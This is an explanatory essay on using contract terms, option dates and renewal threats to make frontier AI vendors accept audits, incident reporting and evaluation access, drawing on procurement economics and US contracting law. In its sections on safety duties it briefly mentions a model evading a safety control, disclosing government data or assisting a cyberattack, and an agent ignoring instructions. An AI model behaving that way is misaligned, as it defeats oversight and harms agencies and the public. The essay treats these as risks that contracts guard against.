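# Contract length and renewal terms as leverage for safety duties on AI vendors

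## How governments buy frontier AI, and what a safety duty in a contract is

US government agencies buy access to frontier AI from private companies under time-limited contracts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. When a contract ends, the agency must decide whether to continue with the vendor, and it can set conditions for doing so. One such condition is a safety duty, a contractual obligation on the vendor meant to reduce harm from its model. An agency can write one into a contract without waiting for legislation. How much the duty achieves depends on when in the purchase the agency asks for it and which company signs the contract.

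### One purchase from solicitation to closeout

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases in depth. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), divides the purchasing process into pre-award, award and post-award phases. An agency might, for example, want a model to help its staff search and draft documents.

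In the pre-award phase, the agency decides what it needs, researches the market and issues a solicitation, which invites companies to make offers and sets out the terms they would have to meet. This is the natural place for a safety duty, because several companies may still be competing and each can include the cost of the duty in its price. In the award phase, the agency evaluates the offers, negotiates and picks a winner. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign, change and end the contract, then signs it.

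A contract might have a one-year base period and four one-year options. An option is the government's right to extend the contract on terms already written, and the vendor cannot refuse if the government exercises it properly. Under Part 17 of the FAR, as rewritten in the *FAR Overhaul*, the officer must give written notice and confirm that funds are available before exercising an option. The officer must also determine, among other things, that the agency still needs the service, that the vendor has performed acceptably and that the price remains fair. The same text forbids options where market prices are likely to change significantly. That rule is awkward for AI services because their prices are hard to predict even a year ahead.

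An option carries the old terms forward, so a duty missing from the first contract is missing from every option year unless both parties sign a change, called a bilateral modification. During the contract, the agency monitors the vendor's work and may end the contract early even if the vendor is not at fault, a power called termination for convenience.

At closeout the parties settle their accounts and the agency recovers its data. If the agency still needs a model, it has to negotiate an extension or run a new procurement, so the terms can change. "Renewal" here means an exercised option, a negotiated extension or a new contract with the same vendor.

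Agencies have used that opening with mixed success. Officials working on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They added metrics and performance requirements to the follow-on contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), by contrast, found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. Its officials did not document their feedback to the vendor, and FEMA continued with that vendor for another 12 months.

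Some purchases include no option to extend. The reseller Carahsoft offered federal agencies a ChatGPT subscription that could start in August 2025 at the earliest, ended on 30 September 2026 regardless of start date, and did not renew automatically. An agency that wanted to continue had to make a new decision to do so.

The agency in this example is also buying a service more than a product. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services. Commercial developers continually update their models, so the model an agency tested before award may differ from the one its staff are using when the agency must decide whether to exercise the first option.

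### The routes by which a model reaches an agency

The simplest arrangement is a contract between the agency and the developer, but even then the rules depend on the purchasing route. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compared the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, March 2026). The most common is a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the FAR, which starts from the vendor's standard terms and limits the government's power to demand more than other customers get. Part 15, which covers negotiated purchases, gives an agency the most room under the FAR to write its own terms, but it is slower, and agencies often avoid it for AI.

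The second route is the government-wide schedule, a catalogue of vendors and prices that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, has approved in advance. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule in August 2025. Agencies that order from the schedule inherit the terms GSA negotiated and have little authority to change them. FEMA faced a similar limit in another purchase, of a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters. It could not meet its deadlines through a new contract, so it used an existing one. Officials told GAO that the existing terms did not let them require the vendor to do testing after award.

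Agencies often buy frontier AI through a reseller. As of late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page tells agencies to contact a reseller for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) The agency places its order with the reseller, which has its own agreement with the developer.

Agencies also get frontier AI through cloud marketplaces and existing software subscriptions. Amazon's Bedrock gives cloud customers access to Claude, and Microsoft builds Claude into its Copilot assistant; both products are widespread in the federal government, according to Lawfare. An agency may acquire a frontier model as an added feature of office software it has used for years. To change the AI terms, it would have to reopen the whole software agreement, so, according to Washington Technology, the default commercial terms usually stay in place.

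An integrator builds other companies' technology into a larger system. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, has built Claude into its own platforms. FedScoop reported that Palantir and Anthropic also offered Claude to federal workers through Palantir's FedStart programme, hosted on Google Cloud. That service involves three companies. An audit of the model would concern Anthropic and a question about the servers would go to Google, but the agency's contract might be with neither.

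The last route is the other transaction agreement, which falls outside the standard procurement rules and contains whatever terms and remedies the parties negotiate. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agency can obtain wide audit rights this way, and a vendor can write in limits on use, depending on how well each side bargains.

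A department can get the same model through several of these routes at once. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how the military used Claude on classified networks through Palantir while Anthropic also had its own agreement with the Pentagon. Tillipman notes that in such cases a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern how people in the field use the model. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so a safety duty reaches a developer with no government contract only if the company in the middle copies it into its own agreement with the developer. Lawyers call this a flow-down. A reseller with a small margin and many competitors has little power to insist on one.

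### Audits, incident reporting and evaluation access

The three duties that matter most here give the buyer different kinds of information. An audit right lets the buyer, or an outside party it names, inspect a vendor's records, systems or practices. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation within an audit. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a vendor's claim that it restricts who can copy its model. Evaluation measures or characterises a model or the organisation behind it.

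> *Illustrative clause:* "Once each contract year, an independent auditor chosen by the Government may inspect the Contractor's records and systems, and interview its staff, to verify the safety claims listed in Attachment A."

The depth of an inspection matters as much as the right to inspect. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If a clause specifies only an "audit", the parties will have to argue later about which level they meant, and the vendor will have reason to choose the cheapest.

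An incident-reporting duty requires the vendor to tell the buyer about a defined failure or breach within a set time. Data-protection law offers a familiar model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers to match the vendor's deadline to their own legal deadline, which is 72 hours for personal-data breaches under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

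A safety duty in a contract might read, "The Contractor shall notify the Contracting Officer within 72 hours of learning that the model has disclosed Government data, evaded a safety control or materially assisted a cyberattack, regardless of which customer was using it."

Most of the difficulty is in defining an incident. Both parties will usually recognise a leaked file as an incident, but they may disagree about whether an AI agent that ignored an instruction evaded a control or made an error. The vendor will also normally see the evidence first.

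Evaluation access means the access, time and permissions that a buyer or outside tester needs to test a model independently. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to agencies that covers part of this. According to GAO's summary, agencies should be able to evaluate a system regularly throughout its life, using test data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data the system handles in actual use.

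> *Illustrative clause:* "At least 30 days before replacing the model in service, the Contractor shall give the Government's testers access to the new version and permit them to attempt uses that the Contractor's usage policy forbids."

The final words of that clause are needed because a vendor's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with the model, can block safety testing. To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it to, and the policy will normally prohibit that request. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, legal protections for good-faith testers, for this kind of work. The clause specifies 30 days because models are updated often, and they warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

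### Whom a duty protects

Safety duties also differ in who suffers if the vendor breaks them. Buyer-protecting duties cover the agency's interests, mainly the security of its data and the accuracy of the outputs it relies on. One example is a ban on training models with the agency's data. Public-protecting duties protect people outside the contract from misuse of the model, dangerous capabilities such as skill in cyberattacks, and misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended.

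Any of the three duties can serve either purpose. An auditor may check whether the vendor has kept an agency's files out of its training data, or whether its filters stop other customers from getting help with a biological weapon. A single category of risk can also involve both purposes. Brundage and colleagues use one category, information security, for both theft of user data, which harms the customer, and theft of the model itself, which could put a powerful system in the hands of criminals.

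The distinction affects how hard the buyer will push. If a model gives a benefits office wrong answers, the office's staff see the errors and its managers have to explain them. If a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital in another country, the office loses nothing and may never hear of it. Government is an unusual customer because protecting the public is part of its job, but the official who signs the contract has the narrower task of getting a working service at a fair price.

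Standard advice on AI contracts is mostly about limiting the buyer's own risk. The government-wide guidance that GAO summarises tells agencies to include terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the European Union, prioritises audit rights and incident notification, but alongside performance measures, record retention and help with moving to another supplier.

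Existing contracts contain less than the advice recommends. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency, 3.0% as cybersecurity, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability. Because these are state contracts for many kinds of AI, they are only a rough guide to federal purchases of frontier models. The fairness terms protect outsiders, the people an agency makes decisions about, but this is different from preventing misuse or testing for dangerous capabilities.

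Commercial buying rules make both sorts of duty harder to obtain. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that Part 12 is ill-suited to compelling disclosure about training data or audit logs, because its premise is that the government is just another customer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make frontier AI audits part of procurement, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Their proposed audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which is a lot to ask for when a government is buying only a chatbot subscription.

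### Purchase conditions, licence terms and regulatory licences

A safety duty of this kind is a condition of purchase that the vendor accepts to make the sale. A vendor that dislikes the condition can decline the sale and still serve everyone else.

A licence term, by contrast, limits the buyer. The vendor owns the model, and the licence sets out what the customer may do with it. A usage policy that forbids mass surveillance becomes a licence term when the contract incorporates it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about such limits, which Anthropic wanted to keep and the Pentagon wanted to remove.

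A regulatory licence is permission from the state to operate at all. A nuclear power station needs one whether or not any government office buys its electricity. A purchase contract cannot replace a licence. As *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* notes, a contract may divide tasks, liability and rights to information between its parties, but it cannot change the status a statute gives them.

The effectiveness of a purchase condition therefore depends on the remedies in the contract and on how much the vendor wants to keep the customer. The vendor's wish to keep the customer matters most when a term is about to end. Kim and Kesari propose that states require a fact sheet about the AI system as a condition of both award and renewal. Providing one is a small burden on a vendor. It is much less certain that the prospect of renewal can make a frontier developer accept, and then comply with, audits,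 incident reporting and evaluation access, including duties that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

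## When the threat of non-renewal changes a vendor's behaviour

A vendor that has accepted a safety duty still has to decide whether to fulfil it. Economists have studied such decisions since the early 1980s, mostly in trades such as catering, bus services and electrical works. In these trades the buyer can often see poor quality but cannot easily prove it in court, so the prospect of more work, rather than the threat of a lawsuit, has to motivate the vendor to perform well. Their models reduce the decision to a few quantities, each of which is harder to estimate for a frontier AI service than for a catering contract.

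### The vendor's choice and the buyer's

Let c be the cost of the duty to the vendor over the term, and R the profit that the vendor will earn only if the buyer renews. Let p be the chance that the buyer discovers a breach before the renewal decision, and q the chance that the buyer then refuses to renew. A vendor that complies pays c and keeps R. A vendor that breaches saves c but loses R with probability p × q. Complying is therefore at least as profitable when

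c ≤ p · q · R.

This version ignores damages, bad publicity and any wish the vendor has to behave well, all of which favour compliance. It also assumes the buyer renews every compliant vendor. If the buyer might leave anyway, because its budget has shrunk or a rival has a better model, the vendor risks less by breaching.

Suppose, as an invented case, that the duty costs the vendor $4 million, the buyer has an even chance of discovering a breach, and $40 million of the vendor's profit depends on renewal. If q is the probability that the buyer refuses to renew after discovering a breach, the vendor complies if 4 ≤ 0.5 × q × 40, so q must be at least 0.2.

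q depends on the buyer's interests. Let L be the buyer's loss from keeping a non-compliant vendor for another term, and S its switching cost, which is everything it pays or loses by moving to another vendor. Refusing to renew makes sense for the buyer only if L > S. If L is $30 million and S is $10 million, the buyer gains $20 million by refusing. If S is instead $60 million, the buyer loses a net $30 million by carrying out its threat.

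A vendor that knew S and L exactly would comply if S were $29 million and breach if S were $31 million. Real vendors have to guess, so the table below assumes that the vendor knows L but knows S only to within $10 million of a central estimate, with every value in that range equally likely.

| Vendor's estimate of S | Buyer's gain from refusing (L − S) | q | Vendor's expected loss from a breach (p·q·R) | Vendor's choice |
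|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $20m | 1 | $20m | Complies |
| $30m | 0 | 0.5 | $10m | Complies |
| $36m | −$6m | 0.2 | $4m | Only just complies |
| $40m | −$10m | 0 | 0 | Breaches |
| $60m | −$30m | 0 | 0 | Breaches |

Over the narrow range from $30 million to $40 million, the vendor goes from having good reason to comply to having none, although the duty and the audit stay the same. A government might still refuse to renew, even at a loss, to show other vendors that it will carry out its threats. But the agency that refuses bears the whole cost of switching, while other agencies get most of the benefit of the example.

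L also depends on whom the duty protects. If a breach would mainly hurt strangers, an agency may put its own loss at $5 million, and a switching cost of $10 million is enough to make the threat of non-renewal not credible.

### How much profit has to be at stake

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out how large a firm's future profit must be for it to keep a promise that no court will enforce. They assume that customers discover quality only after buying, tell one another about it at no cost, and all abandon a firm that cheats once, so p and q, as defined above, both equal 1.

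Even under these favourable conditions, firms cheat when the price only covers the cost of honest production, because they would earn nothing extra on the future sales they lose. Klein and Leffler conclude that the price must be well above the costs the firm could recover by leaving the business. In their model, a firm stays honest if its one-off profit from cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times its profit per period from honest selling, where r is the interest rate per period. At 5% that multiple is 21. The multiple is large because the honest firm expects to keep selling for ever, which no federal contractor can count on.

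An agency that uses competition to bring the price down to the vendor's costs therefore also removes most of R, and with it the vendor's reason to fear non-renewal, perhaps without noticing. An AI vendor may still value a government customer for its prestige or for the sales that might follow, and these benefits count towards R if they would end with the contract.

MacLeod's survey of the theory found that the prospect of repeat business is not generally the most efficient way to enforce an incomplete contract, and that performance pay and better law can often do more. An agency could, for example, withhold part of each payment until an auditor confirms compliance. The vendor would then have money at stake throughout the term, and the agency would not have to make a threat to leave that it could not carry out.

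Where several firms supply the same service, the buyer can make them compete for renewal. *Contract Renewal and Incentives in Public Procurement* (Dalen, Moen and Riis, 2004) models this as a tournament in which the government ranks suppliers by quality and renews the contracts of those ranked highest. Suppliers have the strongest incentive to provide quality when the government renews half of the contracts, because a little more effort rarely changes the outcome if nearly all suppliers keep their contracts or nearly all lose them. But newcomers must pay to enter, so the government has to weigh the stronger incentive against the cost of replacing so many firms.

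There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a government could hardly drop half of them at every renewal. It could instead shift orders among the vendors it already uses, if its staff can work with more than one model.

### Dependence after the award

The buyer's position changes once it has signed. Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, tried to separate the activities a market can govern from those that need some form of regulation. According to Crocker and Masten (1996), this line of work began as an answer to Harold Demsetz, who proposed in 1968 that governments deal with natural monopolies through franchise bidding, in which firms compete for the right to serve the whole market. But bidding may be competitive the first time and much less so the next.

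Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". In UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, his fellow economist Oliver Hart explains it with a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so the market is competitive at first. Once one company has built there, it depends on the mine, because it would have to pay to ship coal in from elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) pointed out that after one side has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, the other side can go back on the deal and take some of that value.

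An agency makes investments of this kind when it connects a model to its records, trains staff to use it and tests it for a particular task. Some of the vendor's advantage also comes from the vendor itself. In *Maintaining competition in recurrent procurement contracts*, a study of London bus contracts, Iossa and Waterson (2019) consider the incumbent's learning on the job, a rival's sunk costs of entry and the buyer's switching costs. A rival that expects to lose may not bid.

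Evidence from Indiana suggests that suppliers use this position, and that the prospect of renewal restrains them. Malatesta and Cheema (2026), in *Dual Anchors in the Shadow of the Future*, examined 430 legal services contracts that state agencies signed between 2005 and 2021. Agencies had chosen the supplier competitively in fewer than 5% of them. Law firms with more earlier contracts with an agency were more likely to obtain higher rates when their contract came up for amendment.

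Indiana also requires an agency that intends to extend a contract to say so at the outset, in a non-binding clause. Among firms with five earlier contracts, the predicted chance of a rate increase was 68.7% without the clause and 56.5% with it. Among firms with 20 earlier contracts, the figures were 91.0% and 53.7%. The clause made no significant difference for firms with no earlier contracts. Agencies chose which contracts included the clause, so they may have used it where relations were already good. The study also measured prices rather than safety. Still, the gap was largest among the most entrenched suppliers, which is encouraging for a buyer that already depends on its vendor.

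### Good behaviour just before the decision

A university canteen in Italy served overcooked pasta for most of 2006. Its five-year contract was due to end in December, and in November the food improved. The university renewed the contract, and by the end of January the food was as bad as before. Iossa and Rey (2009) open *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* with this story, then explain why a rational supplier would behave this way.

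In their basic model, a supplier works for two periods, after which buyers compete for its services in a third. The buyers can observe its performance but cannot write it into an enforceable contract. The supplier's productivity is either high or low and, if it does nothing, stays the same from one period to the next with probability s, which is at least one half. A supplier with low productivity can pay an amount k to perform well now and improve its odds for the next period. It does so in the second period only if

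k ≤ (2s − 1) · d · D,

where d is the weight it gives to next period's income and D is the difference in value between good and poor performance. In the first period it never invests. The reward is further away, the buyers will judge it on its latest performance, and it can always invest later instead.

If d is 0.95, the supplier will spend up to 76% of D to make a good impression when s is 0.9, but no more than 19% when s is 0.6, because buyers can then infer little about future performance from a good performance today. For frontier AI, s is probably low for anything tied to a particular model, since the vendor may replace that model within months. A company's security practices and its honesty with auditors should last longer, so a good record on those is worth more to the buyer and to the vendor.

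Iossa and Rey then let the supplier choose between lasting investment and cheap, temporary effort. When the effort is much cheaper, the supplier invests early in the contract, if at all, and uses temporary effort towards the end. An AI vendor might build a monitoring system in its first year, then assign extra staff to clear a backlog of audit findings in the quarter before the option date. An auditor who visited only in that quarter would see the vendor at its best.

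Other industries show similar patterns. Iossa and Rey cite work by Affuso and Newbery, which found that 25 British rail operators voluntarily invested more in trains towards the end of their franchises between 1997 and 2000. They also cite Stiroh's finding that professional basketball players improved in the year before signing a multi-year contract and declined afterwards.

A buyer can reduce the effect by inspecting without notice and by committing in advance to judge the vendor on the whole term. It could also remove the fixed renewal date. In *Contestable Licensing*, Neeman and Orosel (2004) analyse a scheme in which a firm holds an exclusive licence until another firm offers to pay more for it. They find that this produces efficient outcomes even when nobody can prove quality to a court. A US agency can similarly end a contract early even if the vendor is not at fault, but the threat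 is credible only if a rival is ready to take over.

### How long a term should run

Short terms give the buyer more chances to leave, but the threat of leaving weakens as fewer option years remain. Suppose the $40 million in the earlier example is $10 million of profit in each of four option years, and the duty costs $4 million a year. During the base period, the whole $40 million is at stake and q needs to be only 0.2. A year later, $30 million remains and q must be 0.27. The required q rises to 0.4 the year after that and 0.8 the year after. In the last option year, only the hope of a new contract gives the vendor a reason to comply.

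Meanwhile the agency is becoming more dependent on the vendor. If its switching cost starts at $10 million and grows by $10 million a year, it will be $20 million after one year, which is less than the $30 million loss from keeping a non-compliant vendor. After two years the two are equal, and after three the threat of non-renewal is no longer believable. An agency with a three-year base period would therefore reach its first renewal decision too late. An agency with a one-year base period would have one good opportunity to use the threat. It could use that opportunity to slow the growth of its switching cost, for instance by requiring the vendor to support a trial of a competing model.

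Five one-year contracts would give the agency more control over the terms than a one-year contract with four options, because an option carries the old terms forward. However, the agency would have to run five procurements.

Short contracts take up officials' and bidders' time and make vendors reluctant to invest. A vendor that has to spend $12 million on a secure environment for government testers can recover it at $2.4 million a year over five years. If the agency commits to only one year, the vendor will ask for a higher price or offer something cheaper. The evidence in Iossa and Rey's review is consistent with this. Joskow found longer contracts in the coal industry where investment was specific to the relationship, while other studies found shorter ones in periods of greater uncertainty.

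In Iossa and Rey's basic model, when contracts repeat indefinitely, the supplier invests only in the last period of each one. Longer contracts make it invest less often but more heavily, because the supplier benefits from a good reputation for longer before the next investment replaces it. The best contract is just long enough to ensure that the supplier invests when it needs to. It is therefore longer where investment is costly or conditions change quickly, and shorter where improvements last.

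Taken literally, their model favours long contracts for AI, where conditions change very quickly, but it assumes that the supplier faces fresh competition at every renewal and that the buyer's switching cost does not grow with use. If that cost does grow, a longer contract can weaken the threat of non-renewal faster than it strengthens the supplier's motive. The case for a short first term is therefore stronger for a service that an agency will build into its daily work than for one it could drop in a week. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Competition for the Market* also suggests frequent rebidding where a regulator knows less than the operator, but warns that franchise agreements then need detailed provisions for renewal and the transfer of assets.

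### Breaches that are hard to see

So far we have assumed an even chance of discovering a breach, but for many safety duties the chance is much lower. A buyer may have no way of knowing whether a developer really limits who can copy its model, or whether it ran a promised test carefully. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in the worked example, the vendor's expected loss is only 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million, even if the buyer is certain to refuse renewal. That is less than the $4 million cost of the duty, so the vendor breaches. To change this, the buyer would have to double R to $80 million or raise p to at least 0.1.

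Audit rights and evaluation access are therefore valuable mainly because they raise p for other duties. Their timing matters as much as their depth, because p depends only on what the buyer learns before the renewal decision. An annual audit that reports a month after the option date adds nothing to p for that renewal.

Incident reporting is more awkward, because the vendor supplies the evidence against itself. If a vendor discovers an incident, reporting it brings a chance a of losing the renewal. Concealing it brings a chance p × q, where p is the chance that the buyer finds out and q is now the chance that the buyer refuses renewal after a cover-up. The vendor reports only if a ≤ p × q. If the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of finding out and would certainly refuse renewal after a cover-up, the vendor reports only if doing so carries at most a 10% risk of non-renewal. A buyer that drops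 vendors for the incidents they report will soon receive fewer reports. It does better to renew vendors that report promptly and fix the fault, and to reserve refusal for concealment.

Research on company managers supports the same caution. *Contract Length and Severance Pay* examines renewable fixed-term contracts that require a payment if a manager is dismissed early. Longer contracts cost more to end, but the protection they give can discourage managers from hiding information or manipulating results to avoid being replaced. Some security of tenure may likewise make a vendor more candid, which is a reason not to put its renewal in doubt every year.

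Weak enforcement can also distort the initial choice of vendor. Di Corato modelled auctions for long-term contracts with weak penalties for breach and found that a buyer that ignores the risk of opportunism may not choose the bidder that would serve it best. He suggests eligibility rules as one remedy. For an AI contract, that could mean checking before the award that a vendor can perform the duty.

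### What happened when buyers tied future work to performance

The closest test of a safety duty comes from an Italian company that supplies water and power. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) examines what happened when the company began scoring its contractors for street lighting and electrical substations. In late 2007 its inspectors started checking 136 items of quality and safety. Three months later the company announced that it would base future awards 75% on price and 25% on the contractor's record. Compliance rose from 25% before the announcement to more than 80% after the last of five meetings with contractors.

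Inspectors were already at work before the announcement, but compliance was still only 25%. It rose after the company tied future business to the results, even though the company kept awarding contracts on price alone until 2010. In terms of the inequality, raising p did little until the company added q and R. The meetings may also have helped, since the company used them to explain the system and report progress. The compliance figures compare one company's contractors before and after, with no outside comparison group.

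Decarolis and colleagues could compare the company's prices with those of other Italian public buyers, and they found no significant change overall. Once contractors had established good records, however, the estimated increase ranged from zero to 9% of the reserve price, the ceiling set for bids. At the highest estimate, the extra cost was €2.4 million a year, while the benefit from fewer fatal accidents was €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year. That benefit went to workers, so a buyer can choose to use the prospect of future business to protect people other than itself.

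Contractors improved most on the items that carried the most weight. This did no obvious harm, because the company's engineers considered the list complete. No agency could call a checklist for a frontier model complete, and a vendor might neglect whatever it left out. The company also had many contractors to choose from, and its inspectors could see when a safety barrier was missing.

The evidence that the threat of non-renewal works is weaker where few firms compete. Gautier and Yvrande-Billon (2013), in *Contract Renewal as an Incentive Device*, studied French city bus services from 1995 to 2002, with 664 yearly observations from 111 networks. Cities had to hold a new tender about every six years, but on average only 1.6 firms bid, and the incumbent won 85 of 99 recorded tenders. Firms part-owned by local government kept their contracts in 21 of 22 cases and had costs about 10% above the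 estimated best practice. Private firms kept theirs in 64 of 77 cases and had costs 5.5% above it.

Gautier and Yvrande-Billon attribute part of this difference to the stronger competition that private firms faced at renewal. Contracts that reimbursed all costs are a cleaner test of renewal's effect, because the only thing a firm gained by saving money was a better chance of renewal. Under these contracts, private firms improved only slightly as the end approached, a change that was not statistically significant, and part-owned firms got worse. Private firms that kept their savings improved much more, mostly early in the contract. Keeping savings seems to have motivated these firms more than the prospect of renewal did, although the study concerned costs, which a city can measure far more easily than the safety of a model.

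The threat of non-renewal also loses its force if officials are not allowed to act on what they know about a vendor. Beuve and Saussier (2021), in *Renegotiations and Renewals of Public Contracts*, found that in French car park contracts a moderate amount of renegotiation made renewal with the same partner more likely, but only where the public authority had discretion over the award. If an authority must ignore a vendor's record, q is zero even when its auditors find many breaches.

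## What US law lets the buyer do at the option date, at renewal and after a breach

US law lets officials use what they know about a vendor to decide whether to extend its contract when an option comes due. The government doesn't have to extend the contract, so a vendor that sues over an unexercised option will normally lose unless it can prove bad faith. Officials have much less freedom to change the terms. To add an audit or reporting duty to a commercial contract, the contracting officer needs the vendor's signature, and the main way to get it is to withhold the extension until the vendor signs.

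The FAR Council, which writes the federal purchasing rules, is revising them. Since 2025 it has been posting new text for each part, which agencies have adopted through class deviations, authorised departures from the published rules that take effect before formal rulemaking. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) announced formal proposals in June 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reported that proposals for Part 12 (commercial purchases) and Part 17 (options) followed on 18 September. The Council has set no date for final rules, so contracting officers still work from the deviations.

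### Exercising an option as written

The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 17 requires an officer to make other findings before exercising an option, besides those on need, price and performance. The vendor must not have an active exclusion record, which bars a vendor from new government awards. The agency must have evaluated the option as part of the original competition, and the contract must set the option's price or a way to calculate it.

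The performance finding gives the buyer some leverage to enforce a safety duty at the option date. The text gives "satisfactory or better performance ratings" as an example of acceptable performance, and a vendor that has turned away auditors may not have earned them. But this works only if the duty is already in the contract and somebody has recorded the breach. FEMA's officials kept no record of their complaints about the damage-assessment model, so they would have had little evidence to cite.

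A vendor that declines a new duty has not breached its contract, so the officer cannot lower its performance rating for refusing. The officer can still let the option lapse, because exercising it must also be in the government's best interest. An agency might reasonably conclude that another year without an audit right does not meet that test.

In *Freightliner v. Caldera* (2000), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contract cases, held that the government must exercise an option unconditionally and in exact accord with its terms. A notice that extends the contract "provided that the Contractor accepts an annual safety audit" is legally a new offer, which the vendor may reject. The contracting officer should therefore have the vendor sign a modification adding the audit before exercising the option without conditions.

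### Getting the vendor to sign

Some government contracts let the contracting officer order certain changes alone and settle the price later, but commercial contracts do not. SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions*, a plain-English summary of the standard commercial clause, lists changes by written agreement among its core terms. An agency may ask for more than other customers get, but Washington Technology notes that the vendor has to agree and often expects something in return. The extension may be enough, though if the audit would cost the vendor a lot, the agency will probably have to pay for it as well.

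Competition law limits how much the parties can add to a contract. In *AT&T v. Wiltel* (1993), the Federal Circuit asked whether a modified contract was materially different from the one bidders had originally competed for. If it is, a rival can protest that the agency should have held a new competition. A yearly audit of a service the agency already buys would probably pass this test. A duty to build a $12 million environment for government testers might not, especially if the contract is worth less than that. A large price increase would also make it harder for the officer to find that the option's price came from the original competition.

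Under the standard clause for extending a contract's term, the officer must give preliminary notice at least 60 days before the contract expires, unless the contract sets a different period. This notice does not commit the government to an extension, so an officer can send it on time to keep the option available and continue negotiating until the final deadline. An officer who forgets it may lose the option, and the vendor will then be free to ask for a higher price.

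### Contract length, appropriations and short extensions

Agencies used to need special authority for a contract that could run longer than five years, including options. Smith and Burkhart (2025) explain in *FAR Overhaul Series* that the overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation removed this default limit. A contracting officer can now include options for a sixth or seventh year unless the agency's own rules forbid it, but the contract must still state its maximum length.

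The change allows more option dates, which may look helpful to a buyer that relies on them, but each extra option also postpones the next competition. An agency that left audits out of a contract with nine one-year options would have to ask the same vendor for audits every year for nearly a decade.

Under a multiyear contract, the agency buys up to five years of service at the outset and has no option to exercise each year. It can cancel the remaining years if it lacks funds, but it may then owe the vendor a charge for start-up and other one-time costs, up to a ceiling set in the contract. Declining an option, by contrast, normally costs the agency nothing under the contract. Civilian agencies may use multiyear contracts only if their need is "reasonably firm and continuing". The Part 17 rules let the Department of Defense use them for supplies only where the design is stable, and few buyers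 could say that a frontier model's design is stable.

Agencies have yearly decision dates mainly because Congress funds most of them one fiscal year at a time, starting on 1 October. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and GSA lists the section containing that ban among the laws retained in the Part 17 overhaul. A vendor can therefore lose an option year because of a late budget, whatever its safety record, so it might not read a delayed extension as a protest about audits.

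If the agency and the vendor have not agreed by the end of the term, the agency may need a short extension. Many service contracts include a separate option, clause 52.217-8, that, if properly exercised, lets the government require the vendor to provide up to six more months of service at the contract's existing rates. The extension gives the agency time to move to another model, which makes its threat to leave more believable. To use the clause safely, the agency must have included it in the original contract and evaluated the option when it evaluated the first offers.

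Without that option, the agency can negotiate a bridge contract, which is a short contract or extension with the existing vendor that covers the gap before a new award. The vendor has the advantage in this negotiation because it can refuse to sign, raise its price or insist on leaving out the disputed duty. The agency must also justify buying without competition, and under the statute the agency's own poor planning is not a valid reason. A bridge contract can still include a safety duty if the vendor agrees, but an agency that needs the contract within a week is in a weak position to ask for that duty.

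### Two memos that turn the option date into a deadline

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has twice used the option date to update AI contracts. Memo M-25-22 by OMB director Russell Vought, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), set the purchasing rules that GAO summarised. It covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and any option that an agency exercises on an existing contract after that period.

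The period ended on 30 September 2025, the last day of the fiscal year. The memo applied to options exercised after that date, so an agency with annual options could postpone the new rules for a year by exercising its option for the new year on 30 September instead of a day later.

M-25-22 also does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI used as a component of a national security system. It exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, but probably not a word processor that people use primarily for its AI. An agency that gets a frontier model through its office software must therefore decide whether the software is exempt before it knows whether new duties apply at the option date.

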